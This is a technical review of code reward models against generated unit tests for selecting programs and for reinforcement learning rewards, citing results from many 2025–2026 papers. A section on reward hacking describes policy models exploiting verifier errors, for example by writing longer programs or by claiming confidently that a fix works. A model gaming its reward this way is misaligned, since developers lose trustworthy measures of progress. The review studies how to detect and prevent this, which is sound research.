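In *ACE* (2026), an adversary model writes test inputs without expected outputs, and the method learns from how programs behave on those inputs. This rules out wrong expected outputs, but an input alone cannot show that a plausible answer is incorrect.

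*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for catching more mutants with fewer tests. The model caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.60 tests, while a baseline caught 31.3% with 4.67. Short test suites take less compute to run, but with only two or three tests, one wrong expected output can decide which program is selected.

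## Direct comparisons of reward models and generated tests

The best argument for generated tests is that they show what a program does, however convincing its code looks. A developer can also work out a test's answer by hand and delete the test if its expected output is wrong, whereas a reward model's score allows no comparable check.

A reward model can score programs without a sandbox or expected outputs, even programs that cannot run. It also rarely gives two different programs the same score, whereas tests cannot distinguish between candidates that pass the same tests. Wang and colleagues say that counting passed tests can fail on ambiguous problems and on tasks with only two possible outputs. Each input to a yes-or-no problem has only one wrong answer, so if a test expects that answer, every program that gets the input wrong will pass the test.

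These arguments don't settle which kind of selector picks better programs. Only a few experiments have run both on the same candidates.

### Five programs per problem

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek and colleagues compared four reward models with 13 language models that wrote tests. They used the problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and had GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each. One prompt asked for a correct program, and another asked for a "somewhat incorrect" one and suggested mistakes such as ignoring negative numbers or duplicates.

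The researchers ran these programs on the benchmark tests and kept five per problem, with pass rates spread as evenly as possible from about 0 to 1. The resulting benchmarks are HE-R+, with 164 problems, and MBPP-R+, with 378. For each problem, either a reward model scored the five programs, or a language model wrote ten tests and the researchers ranked the programs by how many tests each passed.

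The table shows how often each selector ranked the best program first and how often it ranked the worst one last. Random ranking would score 20% on both. If several programs tied for first, the selector got partial credit, such as half for a two-way tie that included the best program.

| Selector | HE-R+, best first | HE-R+, worst last | MBPP-R+, best first | MBPP-R+, worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
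| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 40.5 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.2 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 68.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| Tests by GPT-4o | 76.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Tests by DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

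The first four rows are the most informative because they compare two uses of the same Qwen2.5-Coder base model at each size. In one, the model was trained to score programs as an AceCoder reward model. In the other, it wrote tests without special training. The tests were better at picking the best program on HE-R+, by 2 to 3 points (three to five problems), whereas the reward models were better on MBPP-R+, by 10.8 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B.

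The difference may arise because most MBPP task descriptions are a single sentence, so a test writer more often has to guess the expected output. But part of the reward model's lead came from the small number of tests. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote 25 tests instead of ten, its score on MBPP-R+ rose from 68.5 to 72.5, still below the reward model's 74.9. On HE-R+ it rose from 79.1 to 81.8.

Tests written by o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025, beat every reward model on every measure. DeepSeek-R1's tests did too, and its HE-R+ score reached 91.6 with 25 tests. These models reason at length before writing tests, while the reward models read each program once, so the comparison is partly between more and less computation. A verifier that reasons about the candidates, like those in *Aletheia*, would be a closer match for the test-writing models.

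The reward models were much worse than generated tests at identifying the worst program. On HE-R+, AceCodeRM-32B ranked it last 53.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Ficek and colleagues suggest that ranking incorrect programs is partly subjective, since an incorrect program can still have good qualities. AceCoder's training data may also explain the gap. The better program in each training pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, so the reward model was never trained to compare two bad programs.

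The measure also favours generated tests, which estimate a pass rate directly, because Ficek and colleagues define the worst program as the one with the lowest pass rate on the benchmark tests. Poor performance at identifying the worst program would matter to a developer who wants graded rewards for faulty programs, but it has little effect on best-of-N selection.

### How these sets differ from sampled candidates

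A set of five programs, exactly one of them perfect, differs from a real best-of-N sample in ways that probably make it easier to select the right program with generated tests. In a real sample, all the candidates may be wrong, or most may be correct. More importantly, the wrong ones are often close to correct. In Ficek and colleagues' sets, by contrast, the second-best program typically fails about a quarter of the benchmark tests. If ten generated tests are correct and each is as likely to catch that program as a benchmark test is, it has a 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, chance of passing all ten. A program that fails only 1% of the tests would pass all ten 90% of the time and tie with the correct one.

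The bugs are also unusual because GPT-4o often added them on request, when it could presumably have written a correct solution. Negative numbers and duplicates are among the first edge cases a test writer would try. A policy model's real mistakes often come from misinterpreting the problem, and a test writer may misinterpret it in the same way.

The effect on reward models is harder to predict because the perfect program is the benchmark's reference solution, while GPT-4o wrote most of the others. The differences in style could raise or lower a reward model's accuracy, as with the mixed lists in *Themis*.

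The sets are therefore useful for comparing test writers with each other or reward models with each other, but less reliable for deciding whether generated tests or reward models are better selectors.

### CodeScaler against CURE

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE on candidates sampled from a policy model. In their best-of-8 experiment, that model was ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, which is CURE's own model, so it also generated the eight tests per problem that the CURE selector used.

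The CodeScaler paper describes CodeScaler and CURE as comparable in accuracy. CURE scored 43.63 on LiveCodeBench, well above the 37.7 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the general-purpose reward model from which CodeScaler started. In a separate comparison of strict and looser labels, CodeScaler scored 41.29 on LiveCodeBench with eight candidates. If it scored the same here, CURE was about 2 points ahead, but CodeScaler's averages varied by more than a point between experiments.

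The difference in speed is much clearer. Zhu and colleagues timed CURE and CodeScaler on 467 CodeForces problems, using one A100 GPU. CURE took 979.3 seconds to write tests and 516.7 seconds to run programs on them, or 3.20 seconds per problem in total. CodeScaler took 146.1 seconds to score programs, or 0.31 seconds per problem.

Zhu and colleagues write the total time per problem as follows, for N candidates and M tests:

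time with tests = N·T_program + M·T_test + N·M·T_run

time with a reward model = N·T_program + N·T_score

T_program is the time to write one program, T_test is the time to write one test, T_run is the time to run one program on one test, and T_score is the time to score one program. Test-based selection becomes slow when both N and M are large, because every program runs on every test.

Dividing the measured times by the number of operations gives 0.26 seconds to write a test, 0.017 to run a program on it and 0.039 to score a program. If these averages stay the same for larger N and M, selection takes this many seconds per problem, not counting the time to write the candidates:

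| Candidates | Tests | Test-based selection | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 8 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.6 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 87.6 | 2.5 |

The tenfold speedup that Zhu and colleagues report therefore holds for eight candidates and eight tests, but not in general. If the number of tests stays at eight, the speedup falls toward 3.5-fold as the number of candidates grows, because writing the tests takes a smaller share of the total time. With 64 candidates and 64 tests, the speedup is 35-fold.

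The speedup also excludes the time to write the candidates, which is the same for both selectors. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B wrote both the programs and the tests. If it takes as long to write a program as a test, eight candidates take about 2.1 seconds, and the whole process takes 5.3 seconds with tests and 2.4 with the reward model. The overall speedup would then be about two times rather than ten. Running the programs on more processors would reduce it further.

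### CodeRM-8B against a general-purpose reward model

In their main experiment with CodeRM-8B, which used 100 candidates and 100 tests per problem, Ma and colleagues also tried the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. ArmoRM scores answers to all kinds of prompts and has no special training for code. These are the results for two of the four policy models:

| Benchmark and policy model | Random candidate | ArmoRM | CodeT | CodeRM-8B |
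|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Llama3-8B | 53.58 | 62.20 | 65.30 | 72.01 |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 82.96 | 83.50 | 85.30 | 86.38 |
| MBPP+, Llama3-8B | 49.20 | 48.40 | 59.20 | 66.71 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o-mini | 71.59 | 69.00 | 73.40 | 75.20 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama3-8B | 11.98 | 13.10 | 12.61 | 15.21 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 34.83 | 36.31 | 35.13 | 39.20 |

CodeRM-8B's tests beat ArmoRM in all 12 combinations of benchmark and policy model, by 0.9 to 18.3 points. On MBPP+, ArmoRM did worse than random choice for three of the four policy models. These results are strong evidence against using a general-purpose reward model from 2024 to select programs. They are weaker evidence about code reward models, because Ma and colleagues published their paper a month before the AceCoder models appeared.

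Even ArmoRM beat CodeT on LiveCodeBench for all four policy models, although CodeT used tests written by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The margins were small, at most about two of the 168 problems, but they show that a selector that runs code can still lose to one that doesn't if its tests or selection rule are poor.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Each of these papers proposes one kind of selector and compares it with a convenient example of the other. Ma and colleagues chose a reward model that was not specially trained for code. Zhu and colleagues gave CURE eight tests per problem, half as many as Wang and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to 100 tests. CodeScaler also started from a newer generation of models than Qwen2.5, the basis of CURE's 7B model. A gap between two selectors can reflect these choices rather than a general advantage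 of running code or of scoring it.

A fair comparison would start the reward model and the test writer from the same base model and train them on the same problems. Ficek and colleagues come closest with the AceCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder models, but only the reward models had special training. A developer could instead train both on one set of problems with verified solutions. If one model learned from reliable data and the other from data with errors, the results would reflect the difference in data as much as the difference in method.

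Both selectors should choose among the same natural samples, with the average, greedy and oracle scores reported alongside. The policy model that generates the samples should not favour either selector. CURE's model was trained to write tests for its own programs, so its training covered the kinds of mistakes in Zhu and colleagues' candidates, while CodeScaler was trained on programs by a different model. This could favour CURE, but CURE's tests may also share its programs' mistakes. It is unclear which effect is larger, so a good comparison would use several policy models, including some unrelated to either selector.

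For a direct comparison, the selectors also need the same information. Ficek and colleagues found that every language model they tried wrote significantly worse tests when its prompt included a possibly wrong program, even with a warning that the program might be wrong. CodeRM-8B's prompts include a candidate program. A comparison should therefore state what each selector receives as input, and neither should have access to reference solutions or benchmark tests.

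Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet. Ma and colleagues gave their test-based methods equal budgets, but ArmoRM read each of the 100 candidates once, while CodeRM-8B wrote 100 tests and the system ran every candidate on every test, for 10,000 runs. A reward model could use the time it saves to choose from more candidates. By the CodeScaler timings, and again assuming that a program takes as long to write as a test, selecting from eight candidates with CURE takes as long as selecting from about 17 with CodeScaler. An equal-time comparison would therefore give CURE eight candidates and CodeScaler about 17. Another option is to plot each selector's accuracy against its total compute.

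The number of generated tests alone does not measure the effort put into testing, because one good test can be worth many poor ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, point out that writing a complete test for a contest problem is often as hard as solving it. Their system uses inputs without expected outputs and favours candidates whose outputs agree with the largest group. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to much better choices among 64 candidates than 64 random inputs did.

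They therefore trained an agent to search for inputs that distinguish between candidate solutions. It receives a problem and two candidates, runs code over several turns, and writes a program that generates an input. The training reward is 1 if the two candidates give different outputs on that input, 0 if they give the same output, and −1 if the input violates the problem's constraints. On the Olympiad problems, the agent's inputs worked even better than the benchmark's. A new reward model ought to be compared with an agent like this one, and the comparison should account for the agent's extra computation.

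### A few tests first, then a reward model

A developer can combine the two methods. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured accuracy and speed when a few tests remove bad candidates and a reward model ranks the rest. Their tests came from the benchmarks, so the expected outputs were trustworthy and nobody had to spend time writing tests. The results therefore show what good tests can do but don't measure how well generated tests perform.

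Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 128 candidate programs per problem, and the researchers calculated best-of-64 scores from them. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model had trained on contest problems and on mathematics problems solved with code. "Most common" means choosing the program that the policy model wrote most often.

| Selection method | CodeContests score | Programs per second | HumanEval score | Programs per second |
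|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 2.6 | 64,778 | 84.2 | 48,078 |
| Reward model | 6.3 | 23 | 81.4 | 64 |
| One test, then most common | 15.7 | 132 | 87.6 | 1,021 |
| Ten tests, then most common | 17.1 | 121 | 92.5 | 651 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1 | 66 | 90.1 | 73 |
| All tests | 20.7 | 3 | 96.0 | 22 |

On CodeContests, one correct test improved selection far more than the reward model did, and checking a program with the test was about six times as fast as scoring it with the reward model. Using the reward model to rank the candidates that passed ten tests still improved the result by a point. This combination was faster than the reward model alone because the ten tests removed at least 90% of the candidates before the reward model scored them.

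On HumanEval, the reward model lowered the score in both cases. After ten tests, choosing the most common surviving program scored 92.5, while using the reward model to choose scored 90.1. This reward model is small and was not trained on problems like HumanEval's, so a larger one might well help. But its developers should check that it improves on choosing the most common surviving program.

Orlanski and colleagues found that the reward models often gave high ranks to programs with small, character-level bugs that left the overall structure intact. Even one test can expose such a bug. Many contest problems include an example or two in the statement, and a developer can filter programs with those, as AlphaCode did, without generating any tests.

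The filter uses tests that are also part of the final check, so it never rejects a correct program, and this exaggerates the tests' value. Generated tests would reject some correct programs, so it may be safer to remove only the programs that fail most of them.

Orlanski and colleagues conclude that reward models are most useful when each run has a large fixed overhead, such as setting up an environment, or when many candidates pass the filter. Both conditions often hold when repairing large software projects.

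### Combining both on software repairs

*R2E-Gym* (2025) compares reward models and generated tests as selectors on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. A 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each task. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

For the test-based selector, the researchers trained a second agent that explores the project and writes scripts of ten tests each. The selector runs the project's existing regression tests, which check that a repair has not broken anything else, and keeps only the repairs that pass the most. It ranks those repairs by how many generated tests they pass.

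The other selector is a 14-billion-parameter verifier that runs no code. It reads the full record of an attempt, including the agent's comments and the output of its commands, and gives a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities of the words YES and NO. (This differs from a code reward model in the strict sense, since the record may include the results of programs that the agent ran.)

Selecting attempts with the tests alone solved 43.7% of the tasks, and selecting with the verifier alone solved 42.8%. Both scores had almost stopped improving well before the 26th attempt. Combining the two methods raised the score to 51.0%. The tests closed 31% of the gap between the single-attempt score and the oracle score, the verifier 28%, and the combination 55%.

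The combined selector keeps the n repairs with the highest verifier scores and gives each of them

hybrid score = number of generated tests passed + verifier score

The regression tests filter these repairs as before. The hybrid score is the number of tests passed plus the verifier score, which is never above 1 and so mostly breaks ties. Suppose two repairs each pass eight tests and have verifier scores of 0.30 and 0.85, while a third passes nine tests but has a verifier score of 0.05. If the selector first keeps only the two repairs with the highest verifier scores (n = 2), it drops the third and chooses the second, whose hybrid score is 8.85. Without that first step, the third repair would win with 9.05. Including the step raised the overall score from 49.8% to 51.0%.

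Ties were common because, on most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct repair and the best wrong one. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, and many others rejected even the correct repair. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests accepted a wrong repair and rejected the correct one.

The verifier had a different weakness because it evidently relied on more than the code. When the researchers trained it on the final repairs alone, without the record of each attempt, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one example, it accepted a wrong repair while giving most attention to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. Running tests corrects this kind of error, because a program's behaviour does not depend on how confidently the agent describes it.

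More than half of the improvement over the verifier alone came from regression tests that already existed in the projects. Adding only those tests to the verifier raised the score to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests raised it another 3.6 points to 51.0%. Execution and a learned verifier therefore complemented each other, but less of the benefit came from generated tests than a reader might infer from the headline numbers. The quality of the generated tests also mattered, since the combination scored 48.8% with tests from an earlier method that did not let the test writer explore the project.

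Writing more tests was also a better use of compute than attempting more repairs. Increasing repair attempts from 16 to 21 raised the combined score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, usually at a lower cost.

### A verifier that predicts the test results

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a verifier on real test reports to judge repairs without running the tests. The verifier reads a repair, reasons about what would happen if the tests ran, and writes a predicted test report followed by a verdict of 1 or 0. To choose among several attempts, they collect three verdicts on each and submit the attempt with the highest average.

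On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 55.0% of the tasks with one attempt and 68.2% when the verifier chose among eight. On the same eight attempts, two earlier verifiers, from R2E-Gym and the OpenHands project, reached 59.4% and 59.6% respectively. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted report, which makes the verifier work through the tests one by one instead of reacting to a long record of the agent's comments.

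However, their verifier's prompt includes the reference repair written by the project's developers and the benchmark tests that determine whether a repair counts as correct. Neither would be available for a new bug. The 68.2% therefore can't be compared fairly with results from verifiers given only the attempt, and it doesn't show how well the method would work in practice.

Even with a correct solution for comparison, the 32-billion-parameter version judged only 75.4% of the repairs correctly in a separate evaluation. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 77.0%. Predicting what a large program will do is evidently still difficult for models of this size.

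Sun and colleagues also list results for other open models from 2025 and early 2026. Selection raised DeepSWE-32B from 42.2% to 59.0% and SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B from 52.6% to 58.8%, each with 16 attempts. These results are not enough to rank the selectors, because each one chose among attempts by a different agent, and a larger improvement may only mean that the agent's attempts varied more. Comparing the selectors would require running them on the same set of attempts and removing the reference repair and the benchmark tests from the SWE-World verifier's prompt.

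## Whether best-of-N scores predict results in reinforcement learning

For best-of-N selection, all that matters about a reward model's scores is which candidate has the highest one. Reinforcement learning uses every score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, the policy model writes a group of programs for each problem, and each program gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

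Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Suppose two reward models, X and Y, score the same four programs:

| Program | Score from X | Advantage | Score from Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1 | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| Correct 2 | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.13 |
| Wrong 1 | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
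| Wrong 2 | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −0.85 |

Both reward models select the same correct program, so they do equally well in best-of-4 selection. But training with Y makes one of the correct programs less likely and one of the wrong ones more likely.

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning also differ when every program in a group is wrong. Selection then fails whatever the scores are, so such problems cannot separate a good reward model from a bad one. In reinforcement learning with a strict test reward, all the programs get 0 and the policy model learns nothing from that problem. A reward model almost always gives them different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences. Scores of 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09 become advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the top-scoring wrong program is the closest to a solution, the policy model learns something useful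 from a problem where a strict test reward would teach it nothing. Otherwise, it learns to write a wrong program more often.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the reward by exploiting its errors instead of improving what it is supposed to measure. Best-of-N selection can make a program that the reward model overrates at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, but training can increase its probability again at every step.

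A rising reward does not show whether the policy model is improving. To separate real improvement from exploitation, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared grades from the language model used as the training judge with grades from a reference panel, on medical and science questions. The grades diverged most clearly when the training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, while the other judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed on 92%. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is therefore some evidence of how it will perform in training.

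*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers cannot detect reward hacking from training records alone, even if the records include every program, reward and gradient, because the records would look the same whichever rewarded programs were wrong. Developers therefore need evidence from outside training, such as results from running trusted tests on some of the programs at regular intervals.

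A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy model changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A best-of-N score does not distinguish random errors from errors that the policy model can learn to trigger. The same review concludes that random errors mostly slow training, while errors the policy model can learn to trigger make it stall or collapse.

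### AceCoder's reward model against its own tests

Zeng and colleagues trained three policy models twice each, once with the 7B AceCoder reward model and once with the generated tests that had supplied its labels. The test reward was the strict binary label. For training, they kept the quarter of their questions with low average pass rates and widely varying results, and sampled eight programs per question. The scores are averages over the same nine results as in the best-of-N experiments:

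| Policy model | Before training | Reward model | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The reward model did slightly better than the tests for one policy model, slightly worse for another, and clearly worse for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, selecting from 16 programs with this reward model raised the score by 2.4 points, but training with it added only 0.1. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements from reinforcement learning are "less prominent" than those from selection.

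They attribute the poor result for the base model to potential reward hacking but don't report testing this. They could have done so fairly easily, since they had both the reward model's scores and the generated tests. Scores that kept rising during training while the pass rate stalled or fell would have been good evidence of hacking.

The scores on separate benchmarks fit more than one explanation. Training with the reward model raised the base model's HumanEval+ score from 53.0 to 75.6, close to the 78.0 reached by training with tests. But it lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 28.7 to 25.7 and the scores on both full versions of BigCodeBench by 3 to 4 points, while training with tests raised the BigCodeBench scores by about 3 points. The policy model may have learned to exploit the reward model, or the reward model may have been inaccurate on the base model's programs from the start,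 because it was trained on programs by the Instruct version, which had more training in giving complete, well-formatted answers.

### CodeScaler as a training reward

Zhu and colleagues got much better results from a reward model. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 250 steps, sampling eight programs per problem, on three collections of problems. These are the average scores on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces:

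| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (verified tests) | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode (generated tests) | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder (generated tests) | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

Before training, the models scored 24.96 and 31.79. CodeScaler beat the test reward in all six comparisons, but on KodCode and rStarCoder it had an advantage because it had learned from DeepCoder's verified tests, while the test reward used generated ones. The DeepCoder row is the fairest comparison because both rewards derive from the same tests.

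A model trained on test results can be a better reward than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or a fail. That is plausible, especially for problems on which all eight programs fail. But CodeScaler also draws on the general preference data behind its Skywork starting model and on programs from an earlier reinforcement learning run with test rewards, so the total compute needed to use it includes that run. The results have no error bars, so the 1.55-point lead at 8B could be partly luck. The 4.23-point lead at 14B is more convincing because CodeScaler was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 6.2 points.

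A reward model also makes it possible to train on problems that have no tests. When Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 problems written by GPT-4o to the 24,000 from DeepCoder, the 8B model's score rose from 38.56 to 39.60. The improvement is small for almost twice as many problems, but nobody had to write or check tests for the new ones.

### Safeguards and a collapsed run

Running tests automatically rejects a program that cannot run, but a reward model may give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept only answers with a single block of code and check that Python can parse it. An answer that fails either check gets a reward of 0. For the rest, they convert the reward model's raw score z into

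reward = ln(1 + e^z)

which is always above 0. Raw scores of 5, 0 and −4 become about 5.01, 0.69 and 0.02. Without this step, a reward of 0 for unreadable code could be higher than the reward for a readable program with a raw score of −4, because scores from a model trained on pairs have no natural zero. The formula also makes bad programs nearly equal. Raw scores of −4 and −6 differ by 2, but the rewards differ by less than 0.02.

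These checks matter most early in training. The share of invalid answers first rose, then fell from 30–37% to about 7% for the 8B model and 1.3% for the 14B model by step 250.

The training pairs that include programs written for a different problem are another safeguard. CodeScaler gave such programs an average score of −14.85 when trained with these pairs and −6.87 when trained without them.

Training with the Skywork reward model that CodeScaler started from was much less stable. On the 44,000 problems, the policy model's answers became extremely long, the reward fell rapidly and the run collapsed. Its best score before the collapse was 30.98. With AceCodeRM-7B, training did not collapse, but performance got steadily worse. The Skywork run does not look like ordinary reward hacking, in which the reward would have risen, and a developer can detect a falling reward without any trusted tests.

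To check CodeScaler for reward hacking, Zhu and colleagues extended the 8B run on DeepCoder to 650 steps. Both the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising. The AceCoder experiment lacked this kind of evidence, although the extended run covers only one policy model and the same problems that CodeScaler was trained on.

CodeScaler has a weakness that longer training might expose. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the top-scoring program was wrong, and found that these programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring ones. In one example, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53. The wrong program counted the swaps needed to move black balls to the left instead of the right. If a policy model learned to write longer programs, it could raise its reward without solving more problems.

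### A reward model trained without unit tests

*CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) avoids unit tests even when labelling the training data. A language model guides a tree search that writes many pieces of code, and judges records of their execution. The reward model learns from these judgments, so its training labels depend on the language model's opinion of how a program behaves instead of the model's guess at the correct output.

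The *CodeRM-NT* model card by Rishubi, the description published with the model, compares it with generated tests as a training reward:

| Policy model | Generated tests | CodeRM-NT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 57.5 | 58.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 | +0.6 |

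Xia and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. This is true of the averages, but on the separate benchmarks CodeRM-NT was ahead in 19 of 30 comparisons, behind in eight and level in three. Many of these differences amount to only one or two problems. The safest conclusion is that CodeRM-NT was about as good as the generated tests, which would still make it useful where tests are hard to obtain. The model card gives no best-of-N scores, so it does not show whether they would have predicted these results.

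### A worse selector that trained a better model

Zhu and colleagues did measure both uses for five reward models. The table puts the best-of-8 averages given earlier next to the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DeepCoder with each reward model:

| Reward model | Best of 8 | Policy model after training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
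| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |

CodeScaler-8B was the best reward model for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, but the order of the other four changed almost completely. CodeScaler-1.7B was 2.3 points worse than AceCodeRM-7B at selection, yet the policy model trained with CodeScaler-1.7B scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained with AceCodeRM-7B. The better selector was also the better training reward in only five of the ten possible pairs of reward models, which is the number expected by chance.

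Zhu and colleagues present the table as evidence that larger versions of CodeScaler perform better, and do not discuss the reversal. The safeguards could explain part of it, because the CodeScaler runs used the syntax check and the converted rewards, while the original Skywork run did not, and apparently neither did the AceCodeRM run. Adding the safeguards to the Skywork run raised its average from 29.33 to about 32.0. An equal improvement would bring AceCodeRM-7B to about 35.9, slightly above CodeScaler-1.7B, so the safeguards alone might account for that reversal.

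They do not explain all the results in the table. Even with the safeguards, the Skywork model scores 32.0, well below CodeScaler-1.7B's 35.40, though Skywork was 3 points better at best-of-N selection.

A likely reason is that CodeScaler's training data came from Qwen3-8B-Base working on DeepCoder problems. In the reinforcement learning experiment, all three CodeScaler models scored the kind of programs they were trained on, for problems from their training data. In the selection experiment, the programs came from another model and the problems were new. The reversal may come more from testing a reward model on one policy model and using it on another than from a general difference between selection and training. Developers often use reward models this way, since they choose a published one by its published scores.

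### Two verifiers with the same selection gain

Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of SWE-RM, their reward model for repairs to large software projects. The two versions, verifiers A and B, improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy model improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

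To explain the difference, Shum and colleagues measured how well each verifier separates correct attempts from wrong ones, and whether its scores match the true chances of success. They measured separation by AUC, the area under the curve of the true accept rate against the false accept rate as the acceptance threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the four programs at the start of this section, reward model X has an AUC of 1 because it scores each correct program higher than each wrong one. Y scores the correct program higher in two of the four pairs, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random scoring. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

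The other measure is the expected calibration error. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score and calculate the difference between the average score and the share of correct attempts in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. Suppose five attempts score 0.9 and three of them are correct, while five others score 0.2 and one is correct. The differences are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. B's error was about three times as large as A's. B gave many correct attempts low scores and many wrong ones high scores, but its best-of-N results can still be good as long as the top-scored attempt is usually correct.

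The comparison shows that verifiers with similar selection gains can lead to very different results in reinforcement learning. It does not establish that AUC and calibration are the right measures instead, because it covered only two verifiers, which differed in several ways. Each was trained on 20,000 examples. A's examples included two positives for each negative and came from several models and task collections. B's examples included one positive for every four negatives and came from one task collection, with attempts by a model other than the policy model.

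Perfectly calibrated scores don't in general give the same average training update as the true labels, although Shum and colleagues argue that they would. The classifier described earlier learned only how hard each problem is, and gives every candidate 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC across both problems is 0.90. But within each problem all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy model learns nothing.

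Shum and colleagues compute SWE-RM's AUC over 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks together, so a verifier can improve its AUC by recognising easy tasks. An AUC computed separately for each task would better match their training algorithm, which compares attempts at the same task. For each task, the algorithm subtracts the mean score and divides by the scores' standard deviation, so scoring every attempt too high by the same amount does no harm when these scores are the only reward.

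### Training data for a more reliable reward

The amount of training data affected calibration more than selection. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at selection as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to make the selection wrong. Selection improved up to about 25,000 examples and changed little from there to 100,000, but the larger dataset still improved the separation of scores. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, seven times as high as with 100,000.

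The mix of positive and negative examples had a similar effect. These are the results for verifiers trained on the same total number of examples, with Qwen3-Coder-Max writing 32 attempts per task:

| Positive to negative | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0 |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4 |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8 |
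| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6 |

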